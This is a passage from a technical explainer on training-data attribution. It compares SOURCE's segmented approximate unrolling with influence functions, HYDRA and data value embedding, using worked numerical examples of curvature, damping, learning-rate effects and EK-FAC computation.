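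Bae and colleagues write this shift as (1/N₁)S₂r₁, which is correct only if r₁ leaves out the factor 1/N₁. Their definition of r includes it, so the formula counts it twice. If the first stage has 50,000 examples and the second has 1,000, then along the flat direction from before, with curvature 0.01 and ηK = 10 in both stages, a first-stage example moves the parameters by 8.61/50,000, or 0.00017. A second-stage example with the same gradient moves them by 9.52/1,000, or 0.0095, which is about 55 times as much. If each score included its factor 1/N twice, the ratio would be about 2,800. The mistake wouldn't change rankings within either dataset, but a ranking that mixed the two would place second-stage examples far too high.

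The formula also separates two reasons why an example from the first stage may have little effect on the final model. The example may have changed the parameters only slightly, or the second stage may have erased the change. With ηK = 10 in the second stage, a change along a direction with curvature 0.01 keeps 90% of its size, while a change along a direction with curvature 1 keeps less than a twenty-thousandth. An influence function computed on the two datasets combined cannot distinguish these cases, because it has no term for how the second stage alters the effects of the first.

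## How curvature and training length decide what is remembered

Along each eigenvector of the average Hessian H, the segment Jacobian and the segment contribution reduce to ordinary functions of the curvature σ. Without the factor 1/N, they are

S(σ) = exp(−ηKσ) and r(σ) = (1 − exp(−ηKσ))/σ.

Here r(σ) is computed for an example whose gradient along the eigenvector is 1. Both functions depend only on the curvature and the product ηK. This product measures training length better than the number of steps does, because 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 have nearly the same effect as 1,000 steps at 0.01.

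### Sharply curved and flat directions

An example with extra weight pushes the parameters slightly each time it comes up, and the training loss pulls them back in proportion to the curvature and to how far they have moved. In a sharply curved direction, the pull soon balances the push and the displacement settles at 1/σ. The exponential is then close to zero, so almost nothing from earlier segments remains. In a flat direction, the pull is too weak to matter before the segment ends, so the pushes add up to ηK and earlier contributions persist almost in full.

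At a learning rate of 0.1, a displacement halves in about 7 steps if the curvature is 1 and in about 690 steps if it is 0.01. A segment of 100 steps is therefore long enough for the parameters to settle in the sharply curved direction but not in the flat one. The transition happens around a curvature of σ = 1/(ηK), which is 0.1 for this segment.

An undamped influence function divides by σ in every direction, as if the parameters had converged in all of them. The table compares it with SOURCE for one segment with ηK = 10.

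| Curvature σ | Earlier displacement that survives, S | SOURCE, r | Undamped influence function | Influence function with damping 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00005 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 6.32 | 10 | 5.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 9.52 | 100 | 9.09 |

These differences can change which example ranks higher. Suppose the query gradient is 1 in every direction. Example A has a gradient of 1 where the curvature is 1, and example B has a gradient of 0.05 where the curvature is 0.01. The undamped influence function scores A at 1 and B at 5, while SOURCE scores A at 1.00 and B at 0.48.

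Longer training brings SOURCE closer to the undamped influence function. Where the curvature is 0.01, r rises from 9.52 to 63.2 when ηK is 100, and to 100.0 when ηK is 1,000. Where the curvature is 1, r stays at 1.00.

TracIn errs in the opposite direction from an undamped influence function. It uses no Hessian, so it gives all three curvatures in the table the same weight, as if every direction were flat. The fast version of HYDRA, an unrolling method that Bae and colleagues also discuss, does the same because it sets the Hessian to zero at every training step.

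### Damping set by the length of training

The last column of the table follows SOURCE closely because, with damping λ = 1/(ηK), both 1/(σ + λ) and r(σ) tend to 1/σ when the curvature is high and to ηK when it is low. In between, the damped influence function is always smaller than SOURCE, by at most 23%, at a curvature of about 1.8/(ηK). Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions are approximately SOURCE with a single segment. However, SOURCE uses the average gradient and Hessian over the segment, while an influence function uses those of the final model.

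The training set 1, 2, 3 and 10 shows how much this damping can correct. After two steps at a learning rate of 0.1, ηK is 0.2, so λ is 5. Without damping, the influence function predicts that removing the number 10 will shift the parameter by −2.31, but the true shift is −0.471. With damping, it predicts −9.24/(4 × 6) = −0.385. After a hundred steps, λ is 0.1 and damping makes the prediction slightly worse, changing it from −1.50, the correct derivative, to −1.36.

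Wang and colleagues used the formula to set the damping of their influence functions, which people otherwise have to tune by hand. They divided each run into three segments, computed 1/(ηK) for each, and averaged the results, weighted by the number of steps. The damping was 0.0052 for a network trained for 20 passes over 6,144 images of clothing from FashionMNIST. For the same network trained for three passes at a third of the learning rate, it was 0.10, about twenty times as large.

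These two values match the formula if ηK includes the effect of momentum. At the common setting of 0.9, momentum makes each gradient eventually move the parameters ten times as far. Each segment of the longer run has 640 steps at a learning rate of 0.03, so ηK is 19.2 without momentum and 192 with it, and 1/192 is 0.0052. The same calculation gives 0.018 and 0.0091 for the two regression datasets, but the listed values are 0.0017 and 0.00091, about ten times smaller. The formula needs no tuning, but the training length is easy to get wrong.

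Averaging over segments also gives too much damping for an influence function meant to represent the whole run. Three segments with ηK = 10 make a run with ηK = 30, so the matching damping is 0.033, not 0.1. Bae and colleagues used a damping of only 10⁻⁸ for the influence functions in their benchmarks, which left them practically undamped.

With Adam, no single damping value is exactly right. If P is the preconditioner, the damped inverse that corresponds to SOURCE is (H + P⁻¹/(ηK))⁻¹, so parameters that Adam moves in larger steps get less damping.

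### Stopping a solver early has the same effect

An influence function can also acquire damping by accident. Iterative solvers usually build up the inverse-Hessian-vector product as a Neumann series, the matrix version of 1/a = 1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + …. For a vector v, a step size α, a damping λ and the Gauss-Newton Hessian G, the first J terms add up to

α Σⱼ (I − αG − αλI)ʲ v, with j running from 0 to J − 1.

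With λ = 0, this is the geometric series behind the segment contribution, with α in place of η. Wang and colleagues apply the same approximation as before and find that J steps give roughly

(G + (λ + 1/(αJ)) I)⁻¹ v.

Stopping after J steps of size α adds 1/(αJ) to the damping λ that the user chose. For a solver that takes 200 steps of size 0.1, the addition is 0.05. Avoiding this extra damping can take many steps, because α must stay below 1/(σ + λ), where σ is the largest curvature in the network. If that curvature is 100, α cannot exceed 0.01, and a direction with curvature 0.001 needs on the order of 100,000 steps.

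This extra damping is an error in an influence function, because the formula contains the full inverse, but in SOURCE it describes a training run that stopped after a finite number of steps.

Wang and colleagues found that a method's accuracy depends on how it weights flat directions. They used classifiers of handwritten digits and clothing, with a damping of 0.0001. They first restricted the computation to directions with curvature above 0.1, then lowered the threshold in stages to 0.00001. The LDS was higher when they included flatter directions. It also kept rising as the solver ran, even after the sharply curved directions had converged.

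The experiment used only one damping value, about a fiftieth of the 0.0052 that the formula gave for the same networks, so it doesn't show that training length gives the best damping.

### SOURCE and an average of influence functions

If SOURCE with one segment resembles a damped influence function, then with several segments it might seem to resemble an average of such functions. *SOURCE (Approximate Unrolling)*, a page in the Bergson library's documentation, describes the method as roughly equivalent to averaging an influence function across several checkpoints, and refers readers to the paper for a precise account.

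We can test this description in one direction at a time, using three segments with ηK = 10 each, the same curvature throughout, and an example whose gradient falls from 3 to 2 to 1 as the model learns it. SOURCE multiplies each early contribution by S once for each later segment, while the average weights all three gradients equally. The influence functions in the table use a damping of 1/30 to match the length of the whole run.

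| Curvature σ | SOURCE with three segments | Average of three influence functions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.94 |
| 0.1 | 13.5 | 15.0 |
| 0.01 | 50.1 | 46.2 |

The description holds in flat directions, where early gradients still count almost as much as late ones. It fails in sharply curved directions, where SOURCE nearly reduces to the influence function of the last segment. In those directions the average is nearly twice as large as it should be, because it includes gradients whose effects later training has erased. It would be too small if the example's gradient had grown during training. If the gradient and curvature hardly change, the description holds in all directions, but a single influence function would then work equally well.

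Agreement in the flat directions also depends on using the right damping. With each segment's own damping of 0.1, the average at curvature 0.01 is 18.2, just over a third of SOURCE's value. Undamped influence functions would give 200.

SOURCE and an ordinary influence function at an early checkpoint also use different query gradients, which affects every direction. The influence function uses the query gradient at that checkpoint, so it describes how the early model would have changed. SOURCE uses only the query gradient at the end of training, because it is meant to predict a change in the final model.

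### Influence functions as the limit of long training

With a single segment, SOURCE approaches the undamped influence function as ηK grows. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* proves a similar result for exact unrolled differentiation, without segments or a stationarity approximation.

The proof follows the predicted parameter shift during training. Let vₖ be the shift after k steps from removing the example zₘ. In the notation of unrolled differentiation,

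vₖ₊₁ = Jₖvₖ + (ηₖ/B) δₖ gₖ.

Each training step multiplies the existing parameter shift v by the step Jacobian and adds a new push if zₘ is in the batch. Suppose the model has settled at a minimum with Hessian H, where zₘ has gradient g. The curvature shrinks v while the pushes from zₘ increase it, and the two effects balance on average when Hv = g/N. Solving for v gives (1/N)H⁻¹g, which is the influence function estimate.

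The theorem has six conditions and concerns runs of stochastic gradient descent that approach a local minimum. For these runs, the unrolled shift converges with probability one to the influence function at the minimum, with a pseudoinverse in place of H⁻¹, plus a possible component in directions with zero curvature.

- The Hessian of the training loss and the gradient of the example are bounded and change smoothly with the parameters.
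- The learning rates add up to infinity but their squares have a finite sum, as with ηₖ = 1/k.
- The parameters and the predicted shift remain bounded.
- At every local minimum, the example's gradient has no component in directions with zero curvature.
- The nonzero curvatures at the minima do not come arbitrarily close to zero.
- Near the minima, gradient descent with infinitely small steps converges fast enough, and uniformly over starting points.

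None of these conditions requires a convex loss or a unique minimum, though the usual derivation assumes both. Different runs may end at different minima, and the influence function for each run then describes how that run's minimum moves. The restriction to minima is necessary because the shift diverges if training converges to a saddle point, where the loss curves downwards in some direction. For example, with a curvature of −0.1 and ηK = 10, a displacement along that direction grows by a factor of 2.7. The fourth condition excludes another kind of divergence, in which an example keeps pushing the parameters along a perfectly flat direction, where nothing pulls them back.

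The theorem describes a limit but doesn't specify how much training is needed to get close to it. The function r(σ) gives a rough estimate, since it reaches 95% of 1/σ when ηK is about 3/σ. With a learning rate of 0.1, that takes 3,000 steps for a curvature of 0.01 and three million for a curvature of 0.00001. An ordinary training run can therefore be close to the limit in sharply curved directions and far from it in the flattest ones.

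A test on the concrete-strength data compared the changes that unrolling and influence functions predicted at different points in training. The correlation between the two sets of predictions rose to about 90% late in training and was higher at smaller learning rates, as the theory suggests. The measurement gradient had only a tiny component in directions with zero curvature, so the part of the shift that influence functions omit hardly affected the predictions. For generalised linear models, which include logistic regression, this part is exactly zero throughout training. The 90% figure measures agreement between two approximations on a small network, not how accurately either one predicts the results of retraining.

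A second theorem derives influence functions without following a training run. It models the final parameters as a random draw from a Boltzmann distribution, which makes parameters with a lower loss exponentially more likely. As the distribution concentrates on the parameters with the lowest loss, influence functions give the best small shift in the parameters for turning the original distribution into the one with less weight on the example. This requires, among other things, that the example's loss be the same at all the global minima. The result is less relevant to models whose training is stopped early, since their final parameters depend on the starting parameters and the length of training.

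### Predicting a distribution of trained models

Both theorems are part of a broader proposal in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*. A dataset determines a distribution over trained models, and each training run draws one model from it. The paper redefines attribution as predicting how this distribution changes when some of the data are missing. An example's influence is then the difference between the distributions of the measurement with and without that example. This difference can be expressed as the change in mean, the change in variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which is how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other.

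The prediction starts with many models trained on all the data. Adding the estimated shift to each one gives an approximate sample of the models that retraining would produce. Either influence functions or unrolling can estimate the shift. In these experiments, unrolling updates vₖ alongside the parameters, so it does not need to store the training run. But it needs a separate vector for each example or group whose removal is being studied, which makes it impractical for scoring a large training set.

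In the concrete experiment, the samples that unrolling predicted were closer to those from actual retraining than the original models' samples were, both in their means and in Wasserstein distance. When single examples were removed, the correlation between predicted and actual means approached 90% with hundreds of seeds.

Which data appear influential depends on how the difference is measured. In a regression problem with one input variable, removing one training point changes the average prediction most. Removing its neighbour changes the average only modestly but makes the predictions vary far more between runs.

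A larger comparison ranked 20 random subsets of the data, each with 10% of the examples missing, by their effect on 50 retrained models. The top tenths by change in mean and by Wasserstein distance overlapped by 47% for concrete and 54% for handwritten digits. The top tenths by change in mean and by change in variance overlapped by only 8% and 11%, about as much as unrelated rankings would. Some of this disagreement must be noise, because the top tenth contains only two subsets and 50 models give only a rough estimate of variance.

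The LDS ranks subsets by their effect on the mean, so it does not measure errors in the predicted spread. It also does not depend on the overall scale of the predictions, which matters for the Wasserstein distance. When the comparison scored methods on changes in variance, only exact unrolling did well. Influence functions did not, even with the exact Hessian, although in a separate demonstration they identified handwritten digits whose removal made the measurement less variable. The comparison did not include SOURCE, which estimates an average shift over batch orders, so it is designed to predict the mean.

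## When gradients and curvature change within a segment

SOURCE represents each segment with one average gradient, one average Hessian and one average learning rate. If these quantities change a lot within a segment, the averages can lead to wrong estimates of how far an example moved the parameters and how much of that change remained after later training. A large learning rate or negative curvature causes further errors, which shorter segments don't remove.

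### Curvature that changes in size or direction

If the curvatures change but the eigenvectors stay fixed, the approximation of the segment Jacobian S loses little accuracy. The fraction of a displacement that remains after the segment depends on the sum of ηₖσₖ over the steps, and with a constant learning rate the average curvature gives the same sum. The approximation of the segment contribution r is less robust, as the earlier example of rising and falling curvature showed.

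A varying learning rate can also make S inaccurate. Practitioners often warm up the learning rate, raising it from a very small value over the first few thousand steps. Suppose the curvature is 1 for 50 steps at a learning rate of 0.02, then 0.1 for 50 steps at 0.18. Multiplying learning rate, curvature and number of steps for each period and adding the results gives 1.9, so about 15% of a displacement remains. SOURCE instead multiplies the average learning rate of 0.1 by the average curvature of 0.55 and by 100 steps, which gives 5.5, so it predicts that 0.4% remains. Weighting each checkpoint's Hessian by the learning rate at that point would remove this error, but Bae and colleagues take plain averages.

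The error is worse when the eigenvectors turn within a segment. Suppose the first half of a segment has a curvature of 1 along one direction and 0 at right angles to it, and the curved direction turns by 45 degrees for the second half. Each half has ηK = 5, which removes over 99% of any displacement along its own curved direction. A displacement of length 1 along the first curved direction shrinks to 0.005 by the end of the segment. If the halves were swapped, 0.50 would remain, because the tilted half would remove only part of the displacement and turn the rest towards the other half's flat direction.

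The step Jacobians of the two halves do not commute, meaning their product depends on their order. The average Hessian is the same for either order, so SOURCE with one segment gives 0.09 in both cases. Splitting the segment where the direction changes would give the right answer for either order.

### Early training and the choice of boundaries

Bae and colleagues acknowledge that gradients and Hessians may change drastically while a large transformer is being pretrained. Their experiments do not cover that case. They fine-tuned existing pretrained language models, and trained only small image and regression models from scratch.

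*Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence from pretraining Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters, on 1% of the Pile, a large text collection. The gradients were large and unstable for roughly the first 2,000 steps, then shrank quickly and later declined slowly. The paper estimates that examples from the opening phase had an exceptionally large influence on the final model, though the phase took up less than 4% of training. If SOURCE divided such a run into equal thirds, this phase would make up at most an eighth of the first segment. Six evenly spaced checkpoints would miss it, since the first would come a sixth of the way through training.

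Wang, Song and colleagues also conclude that the curvature falls, but they approximate the Hessian by summing the outer product of each example's gradient with itself, so smaller gradients lower the estimated curvature. This approximation can exaggerate the fall. For a two-class classifier with one output score, let p be the probability of the correct class. The outer product gives a curvature of (1 − p)² with respect to the score, while the Gauss-Newton value is p(1 − p). As p rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the first falls from 0.81 to 0.01, but the second is 0.09 at both ends. The Pythia run is therefore good evidence that the average gradient drifts, but weaker evidence about the Hessian.

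Besides using more segments, Bae and colleagues suggest automatically placing the boundaries where the Hessian or the gradients change, but they left this for future work. In their experiments, they split each run into equal parts or where the dataset changed. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues also used three segments when they built on SOURCE a year later.

Any such rule would depend on which checkpoints exist. One can choose the segment boundaries after training, but only if the parameters were saved at the right moments, so it makes sense to save more often near the start of training.

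Drift early in training also matters more in directions where the later curvature is low. With three segments of ηK = 10 each, 82% of an error in the first segment's contribution survives where the later curvature is 0.01, but almost none survives where it is 1. If a low-curvature direction was flat from the beginning, r is close to ηKg there, and the error comes almost entirely from the average gradient. Gradient norms take much less compute to track than curvature, and they would be a reasonable first guide to where the early boundaries belong.

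The closest thing to a tested warning signal is a formula from Deng and colleagues that uses only the original run to estimate how far an unrolled estimate is from the true change in the parameters. Its values had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the errors they measured by retraining. The formula captures the error of linear extrapolation in exact unrolling, not the error of averaging within a segment, so it cannot be used to place segment boundaries. Someone could test a measure of averaging error in the same way.

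*Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025) approximates a damped influence function by simulating gradient steps with constant curvature. The LDS rose sharply over the first 200 simulated steps and then levelled off, but it fell slightly in very long simulations with the largest step size. The paper attributes this fall to the simulation leaving the region where the fixed curvature holds. This is only weak, indirect evidence about how long a fixed Hessian stays useful in a training run, because the decline was small and the steps were simulated around one trained model.

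### Learning rates near the stability limit

The matrix exponential approximates the exact factor (1 − ησ)ᴷ poorly when training steps are large. The table shows how much the two differ around ησ = 2. It also compares the segment contributions, multiplied by σ so that a fully converged direction has a value of 1.

| ησ | Steps | Exact S | Exponential S | Exact r × σ | Exponential r × σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
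| 0.5 | 10 | 0.001 | 0.007 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 1.9 | 10 | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| 1.99 | 100 | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 2.1 | 9 | −2.36 | 0.00 | 3.36 | 1.00 |
| 2.1 | 10 | 2.59 | 0.00 | −1.59 | 1.00 |

Once ησ exceeds 1, every step overshoots the minimum and flips the sign of the displacement. When ησ is just below 2, the displacement shrinks only slowly. At ησ = 2.1, the contribution changes sign between the ninth and tenth steps, but the exponential formula gives the value for a direction that has converged.

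In full-batch gradient descent, the largest curvature often rises until ησ reaches this limit of about 2 and then hovers there, a pattern known as the edge of stability. ησ can exceed 2 without training diverging because the curvature falls again as the parameters move. A constant average Hessian cannot represent this fall either.

The error has a limited effect because it occurs only in the sharpest directions. With a learning rate of 0.1, a direction with ησ = 2.1 has a curvature of 21. After ten steps, the exact contribution there is −0.08 and SOURCE's estimate is 0.05, compared with 1.0 in a flat direction. The error matters when the query and the training example both have large gradients along the sharp direction.

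Exact unrolling avoids the exponential, but it can overflow. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) applied the exact method MAGIC to models that were acquiring new capabilities, and over a full run the numbers became too large for the computer to represent. Repeated multiplication by factors larger than 1 would explain this. Clipping the numbers gave scores that didn't predict the results of retraining, while scores from unrolling over short windows did. SOURCE can't overflow in this way, because with a Gauss-Newton Hessian and the exponential no factor exceeds 1. Its scores stay finite, but they can still be inaccurate when the real run amplifies small changes.

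### Negative curvature

The Gauss-Newton Hessian AᵀCA leaves out the curvature of the network's outputs. For one training example, with oⱼ standing for the j-th output, the missing term is

Σⱼ (∂L/∂oⱼ) ∇²oⱼ.

This term can be negative, and it can outweigh AᵀCA.

Suppose AᵀCA contributes a curvature of 0.05 in some direction and the missing term contributes −0.10. The true curvature is then −0.05, so a displacement grows by a factor of exp(0.5) = 1.65 over a segment with ηK = 10. SOURCE uses a curvature of 0.05 instead, which shrinks the displacement by a factor of exp(−0.5) = 0.61. Over three such segments, an example with a constant gradient of 1 contributes 69.6, but SOURCE estimates 15.5.

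The size of the omitted term depends on how badly the model fits the data, because the derivatives ∂L/∂oⱼ multiply it. With cross-entropy, the derivative for the correct class is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gives that class. This is about −0.9 for an untrained classifier with ten classes and −0.01 once p reaches 0.99. The omission can therefore be serious early in training and for noisy labels that the model never learns, but it matters little near the end of training if the model fits the data well.

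The SOURCE formula does not require positive curvature. At σ = −0.05 it correctly gives r = 13.0, while an undamped influence function gives −20, which has the wrong sign. Bae and colleagues chose the Gauss-Newton Hessian partly to avoid numerical instability, which can arise because the exponential grows quickly when curvature is negative. With ηK = 10, a curvature of −0.5 multiplies a displacement by 148 over one segment and by more than three million over three segments. One badly estimated eigenvalue could then determine every score. Accepting some error in directions of negative curvature seems a sensible way to avoid this.

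### When the position of an example matters

SOURCE averages over batch orders, which loses little information when training makes many passes over the data, because each example appears early, midway and late in the run. Large language models are often trained with only one pass, so each example appears only once, but SOURCE still spreads its effect over the whole run.

Suppose a single pass is divided into three segments with ηK = 10 each, and every example has a gradient of 1 in a direction with a curvature of 0.1. Without the factor 1/N, SOURCE assigns each example a contribution of 9.5. The actual contributions average 2.6 for examples in the first third, 7.0 in the second and 19.0 in the last. A user who knows which third an example came from can recover that third's average by keeping only that segment's term in the chained sum and multiplying it by three. This still doesn't account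 for the example's position within the segment.

Losing information about timing matters most to someone investigating one particular model. SOURCE and influence functions each give two identical documents the same score, even if one appeared at the start of the run and the other at the end. The two documents may have affected the model very differently. Wang, Song and colleagues make this argument about valuing the data behind a deployed model. Developers also need to know about timing when they plan the order of the data or decide when in training careful filtering is worthwhile.

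The lost detail might not help predict a new training run anyway. In *MathaMAGICal*, the rankings of individual examples from one run did not carry over to another. Only patterns in whole families of examples reappeared, and they did so among the most extreme scores.

### HYDRA keeps the steps and drops the Hessian

*HYDRA* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) instead simplifies unrolling by setting the Hessian of the training loss to zero, while still following the actual training steps, including momentum. Only weight decay, a standard penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² on large parameters, then shrinks the effect of earlier changes to the parameters. For plain gradient descent, each step Jacobian becomes (1 − ηλ)I, which is very close to the identity.

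The algorithm runs alongside training and keeps a vector for each tracked example that estimates how the current parameters depend on that example's weight. At each step it shrinks the vector slightly for weight decay and, if the example is in the batch, subtracts a multiple of the example's gradient. The example's score is the dot product of its final vector with the query gradient. The method is fast because it computes no Hessian-vector products. On an image network with 176,000 parameters, tracking 20,000 examples for one pass through the data took about three minutes without the Hessian and 49 hours with it.

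Memory is the larger problem. For the smaller network in the experiments, with 61,706 parameters, storing one vector of that length for each of the 60,000 training images in FashionMNIST takes about 15 gigabytes, and momentum doubles this. The alternative is to save every parameter vector from the run and compute the scores afterwards, which has the same storage problem as exact unrolling.

Two theorems are meant to justify dropping the Hessian. The first assumes, among other things, that training converges, the learning rate never rises and the exact derivative has a norm below some constant M. It bounds the error by

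L M η₁/(ηₜ λ),

where L is an upper limit on the curvature. With a constant learning rate, L = 10 and λ = 0.001, the bound is 10,000 times M. Estimating zero influence for every example would guarantee an error below M, so in such a case the theorem offers no reassurance.

According to the second theorem, the error vanishes if the learning rate decays exponentially. This fails in a one-parameter example where the learning rate starts at 0.1 and halves at every step, the curvature is 1, the training example's gradient stays at 1, and weight decay is negligible. HYDRA's estimate approaches a shift of 0.200, while the exact derivative approaches 0.187. The gap remains because the learning rates add up to only 0.2, so the later steps are too small to correct it.

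The measurements are more encouraging than the theory. Chen and colleagues tracked 500 FashionMNIST images through 200 passes and compared HYDRA and influence functions with unrolling that included the Hessian. After the first 100 passes, HYDRA gave the wrong sign for 1.4% of the images and influence functions for 13.0%. Their rank correlations with the unrolled estimates were 0.986 and 0.820. These figures measure agreement with another estimate, and Bae and colleagues later found that HYDRA predicted actual retraining less accurately than influence functions did. The two results may differ partly because Chen and colleagues define an example's contribution by default as its effect on the average test loss, while the LDS is computed separately for each query.

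HYDRA also did well at finding bad labels. Chen and colleagues randomised 80% of the labels in three image datasets, discarded the 80% of examples with the lowest scores, and retrained. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 72% with HYDRA, 42% with influence functions and 31% with no filtering. On FashionMNIST, filtering with influence functions removed so many useful images that accuracy fell from 79% to 63%, while filtering with HYDRA raised it to 87%. A method can do well at this task without predicting how removing examples affects individual queries.

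### Data value embedding keeps the order of the data

Data value embedding, the method of Wang, Song and colleagues, estimates the effect of leaving an example out of one particular training step. It keeps the actual batches and their order, and a product of step Jacobians carries each push to the end of the run. The embedding of an example z at step s is

e(z) = (ηₛ/B) (I − ηₜ₋₁Hₜ₋₁) ⋯ (I − ηₛ₊₁Hₛ₊₁) g(z),

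where g(z) is the example's gradient at that step. The embedding doesn't involve the query, so one can compute it once, store it, and later score any query with a dot product.

The saving comes from replacing the Hessian Hₖ with the average of g(z)g(z)ᵀ over the batch at step k, the outer products whose bias was discussed above. The long product then reduces to I − M, which gives a simple backward algorithm. Here M is the sum of e(z)g(z)ᵀ over all examples in later batches.

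1. During training, save a compressed gradient for every example in every batch.
2. After training, set M to zero and begin at the last step.
3. For each example in the batch, compute e(z) = (ηₛ/B)(g(z) − M g(z)).
4. Add e(z)g(z)ᵀ to M for every example in that batch, and move back one step.

In the third line, M g(z) is large when later examples have gradients similar to g(z), so an example loses influence if similar ones follow it. In the large experiments, random projections reduce the gradients to 1,024 numbers per layer, and the method treats the layers as independent so that M stays small.

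The backward pass goes through the steps one at a time, but Wang, Song and colleagues also describe a parallel version. It divides the run at evenly spaced checkpoints and works backwards through all the pieces at once. For each piece, it computes embeddings that describe an example's effect at the end of that piece, and the product of the piece's step Jacobians. Multiplying the embeddings by the products for all later pieces gives the effect on the final model. This has the same form as SOURCE's chained sum, but the pieces keep every step and are used only to save time. Dividing the run this way introduces no error, so the placement of the boundaries doesn't affect the scores.

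To check accuracy, they trained small networks on a tenth of the MNIST handwritten digits, removed each of 100 images in turn, and retrained with everything else unchanged, including the batch order. For a convolutional network after ten passes, the rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.82 when they removed the image from the last pass only and 0.68 when they removed it from every pass. With a simpler network, estimates from influence functions had almost no correlation with the actual effects. These tests used plain gradient descent and uncompressed gradients. Because only the removed image changed between runs, the figures are not comparable with LDS values, which average over seeds.

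On Pythia-410M, data value embedding computed and stored embeddings for 668 examples a second, compared with 42 for LoGRA, an efficient implementation of influence functions. Both needed about 170 gigabytes of disk space. Data value embedding is faster because it reuses gradients from training, so researchers have to plan for it before the run begins. SOURCE can work from ordinary checkpoints after training.

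After the brief opening phase of high influence, the scores stayed low for a long stretch and then rose gradually towards the end. In a separate example, GPT-2 made three passes over a collection of Wikipedia articles, and the query exactly matched one training passage, about a military video game. After the first pass, the method ranked a passage on the history of war above the matching passage. The matching passage ranked first after the second and third passes. Its position in the training order had reduced its influence in the first pass, an effect that a method that ignores order cannot represent.

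The size of the opening peak may be exaggerated, because Wang, Song and colleagues trained their language models with AdamW but computed the embeddings as though they had used plain gradient descent. With AdamW, large early gradients do not produce correspondingly large steps. A further experiment supports the broad pattern without relying on the scores. Choosing training batches carefully only during the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 gave 96% of the improvement from doing so throughout, with less than a fifth of the extra computation.

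Their theoretical guarantee, which bounds the error of unrolling by a constant that doesn't grow with the number of steps T, also assumes favourable conditions. The learning rate at step t must be C/√(Tt), and the curvature must fall at least as fast as 1/√t. The learning rates then add up to about 2C however long the run is, so a longer run divides the same total into smaller steps, which is not how developers usually extend training.

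Deng and colleagues tested the method on models trained with AdamW by actually removing data from single steps. For the language model Llama 3.2-1B, fine-tuned at a learning rate of 0.0000005, the method's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.33 with the retraining results. Their corrected version, which follows AdamW's updates, reached 0.67. At a learning rate twelve times higher, these correlations fell to 0.16 and 0.28. Estimates were also more accurate for removals near the end of training than for early ones. Attribution can therefore still be unreliable over a long run with large steps, even when the method keeps every batch in order and accounts for the optimiser.

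## Computing the averages and matrix exponentials in a real network

SOURCE requires each segment's average Hessian H and two functions of it. The first is the segment Jacobian exp(−ηKH), and the second is the matrix (I − exp(−ηKH))H⁻¹, which turns an example's average gradient into its segment contribution. For GPT-2, the largest model in the original experiments with 120 million parameters, the Hessian would have more than 10¹⁶ entries. Bae and colleagues therefore approximate it with EK-FAC (Eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature), which treats each layer separately and gives its eigenvectors and curvatures explicitly. Both matrix functions can then be computed with arithmetic on individual curvatures.

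### From checkpoints to scores

For a model trained with plain stochastic gradient descent, the computation has seven steps.

1. Save C checkpoints during training, along with the learning rate at every step. Divide the run into L segments and assign each checkpoint to its segment.
2. For each segment, note the number of steps K and the average learning rate η.
3. For each segment, fit EK-FAC to the average Gauss-Newton Hessian over the segment's checkpoints.
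4. Compute the query gradient u = ∇f(q, θₜ) at the final parameters, and begin with the last segment.
5. Split u into components along the segment's eigenvectors, multiply each component by (1 − exp(−ηKσ))/σ, where σ is the curvature along that eigenvector, and put the components back together. Call the result w.
6. At each checkpoint in the segment, compute the gradient of every training example and take its dot product with w. Average these products over the segment's checkpoints and add the result to the example's score.
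7. Multiply each component of u by exp(−ηKσ), move to the segment before, and repeat from step 5 until the first segment is done.

Step 6 does not need to store average gradients, because the average of the dot products equals the dot product with the average gradient. It is usually the slowest step, since it computes the gradient of every training example at every checkpoint. Several queries can share these gradients if we first compute each query's vectors w for all the segments.

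Rounding error can make step 5 inaccurate in very flat directions. If ηKσ is 10⁻⁸, 32-bit arithmetic rounds exp(−ηKσ) to exactly 1, so the factor comes out as 0 when it should be ηK. Standard numerical libraries have a function, usually called expm1, that avoids this by computing exp(x) − 1 accurately for small x.

The position of the checkpoints also affects the averages. EleutherAI's *GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText-2 with checkpoints and optimizer state* is a public copy of one of Bae and colleagues' experiments, with 1,746 training steps and a checkpoint every 291. If training is split into three equal segments, each has one checkpoint in the middle and one at the end. Suppose an example's gradient falls steadily from 3 to 1 during a segment. Its true average is 2, but the gradients at the two checkpoints are 2 and 1, which average 1.5. Adding the checkpoint at the start of the segment and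 weighting the three by ¼, ½ and ¼ would give the correct value. This would take little extra work, because only the first segment needs an additional checkpoint. Each later segment starts at the checkpoint where the previous one ended.

The scores usually cover only some of the parameters. Bae and colleagues left out the embedding and normalisation layers. In GPT-2, the embeddings, which convert words and their positions into vectors, hold nearly a third of the parameters. In their work on inverse-Hessian-vector products, Wang and colleagues used only GPT-2's feed-forward layers, which hold less than half of its parameters.

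### EK-FAC for one layer

Suppose a layer multiplies its input vector a by a weight matrix W to produce the output s = Wa. If d is the gradient of the loss with respect to s, then the gradient with respect to W is daᵀ, whose entry in row i and column j is dᵢaⱼ. EK-FAC relies on this product form.

The gradients here use labels sampled from the model's predictions instead of the true labels. For the usual losses, the average squared component of such a gradient along any direction equals the Gauss-Newton curvature in that direction. In the earlier two-class classifier, if the correct class has predicted probability p, the sampled label is correct with probability p, which gives a squared gradient of (1 − p)², and wrong with probability 1 − p, which gives p². The average is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p), which is the Gauss-Newton value. True labels would give (1 − p)², the biased value that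 data value embedding uses.

EK-FAC first computes two covariance matrices over the training set:

X = average of aaᵀ, and Y = average of ddᵀ.

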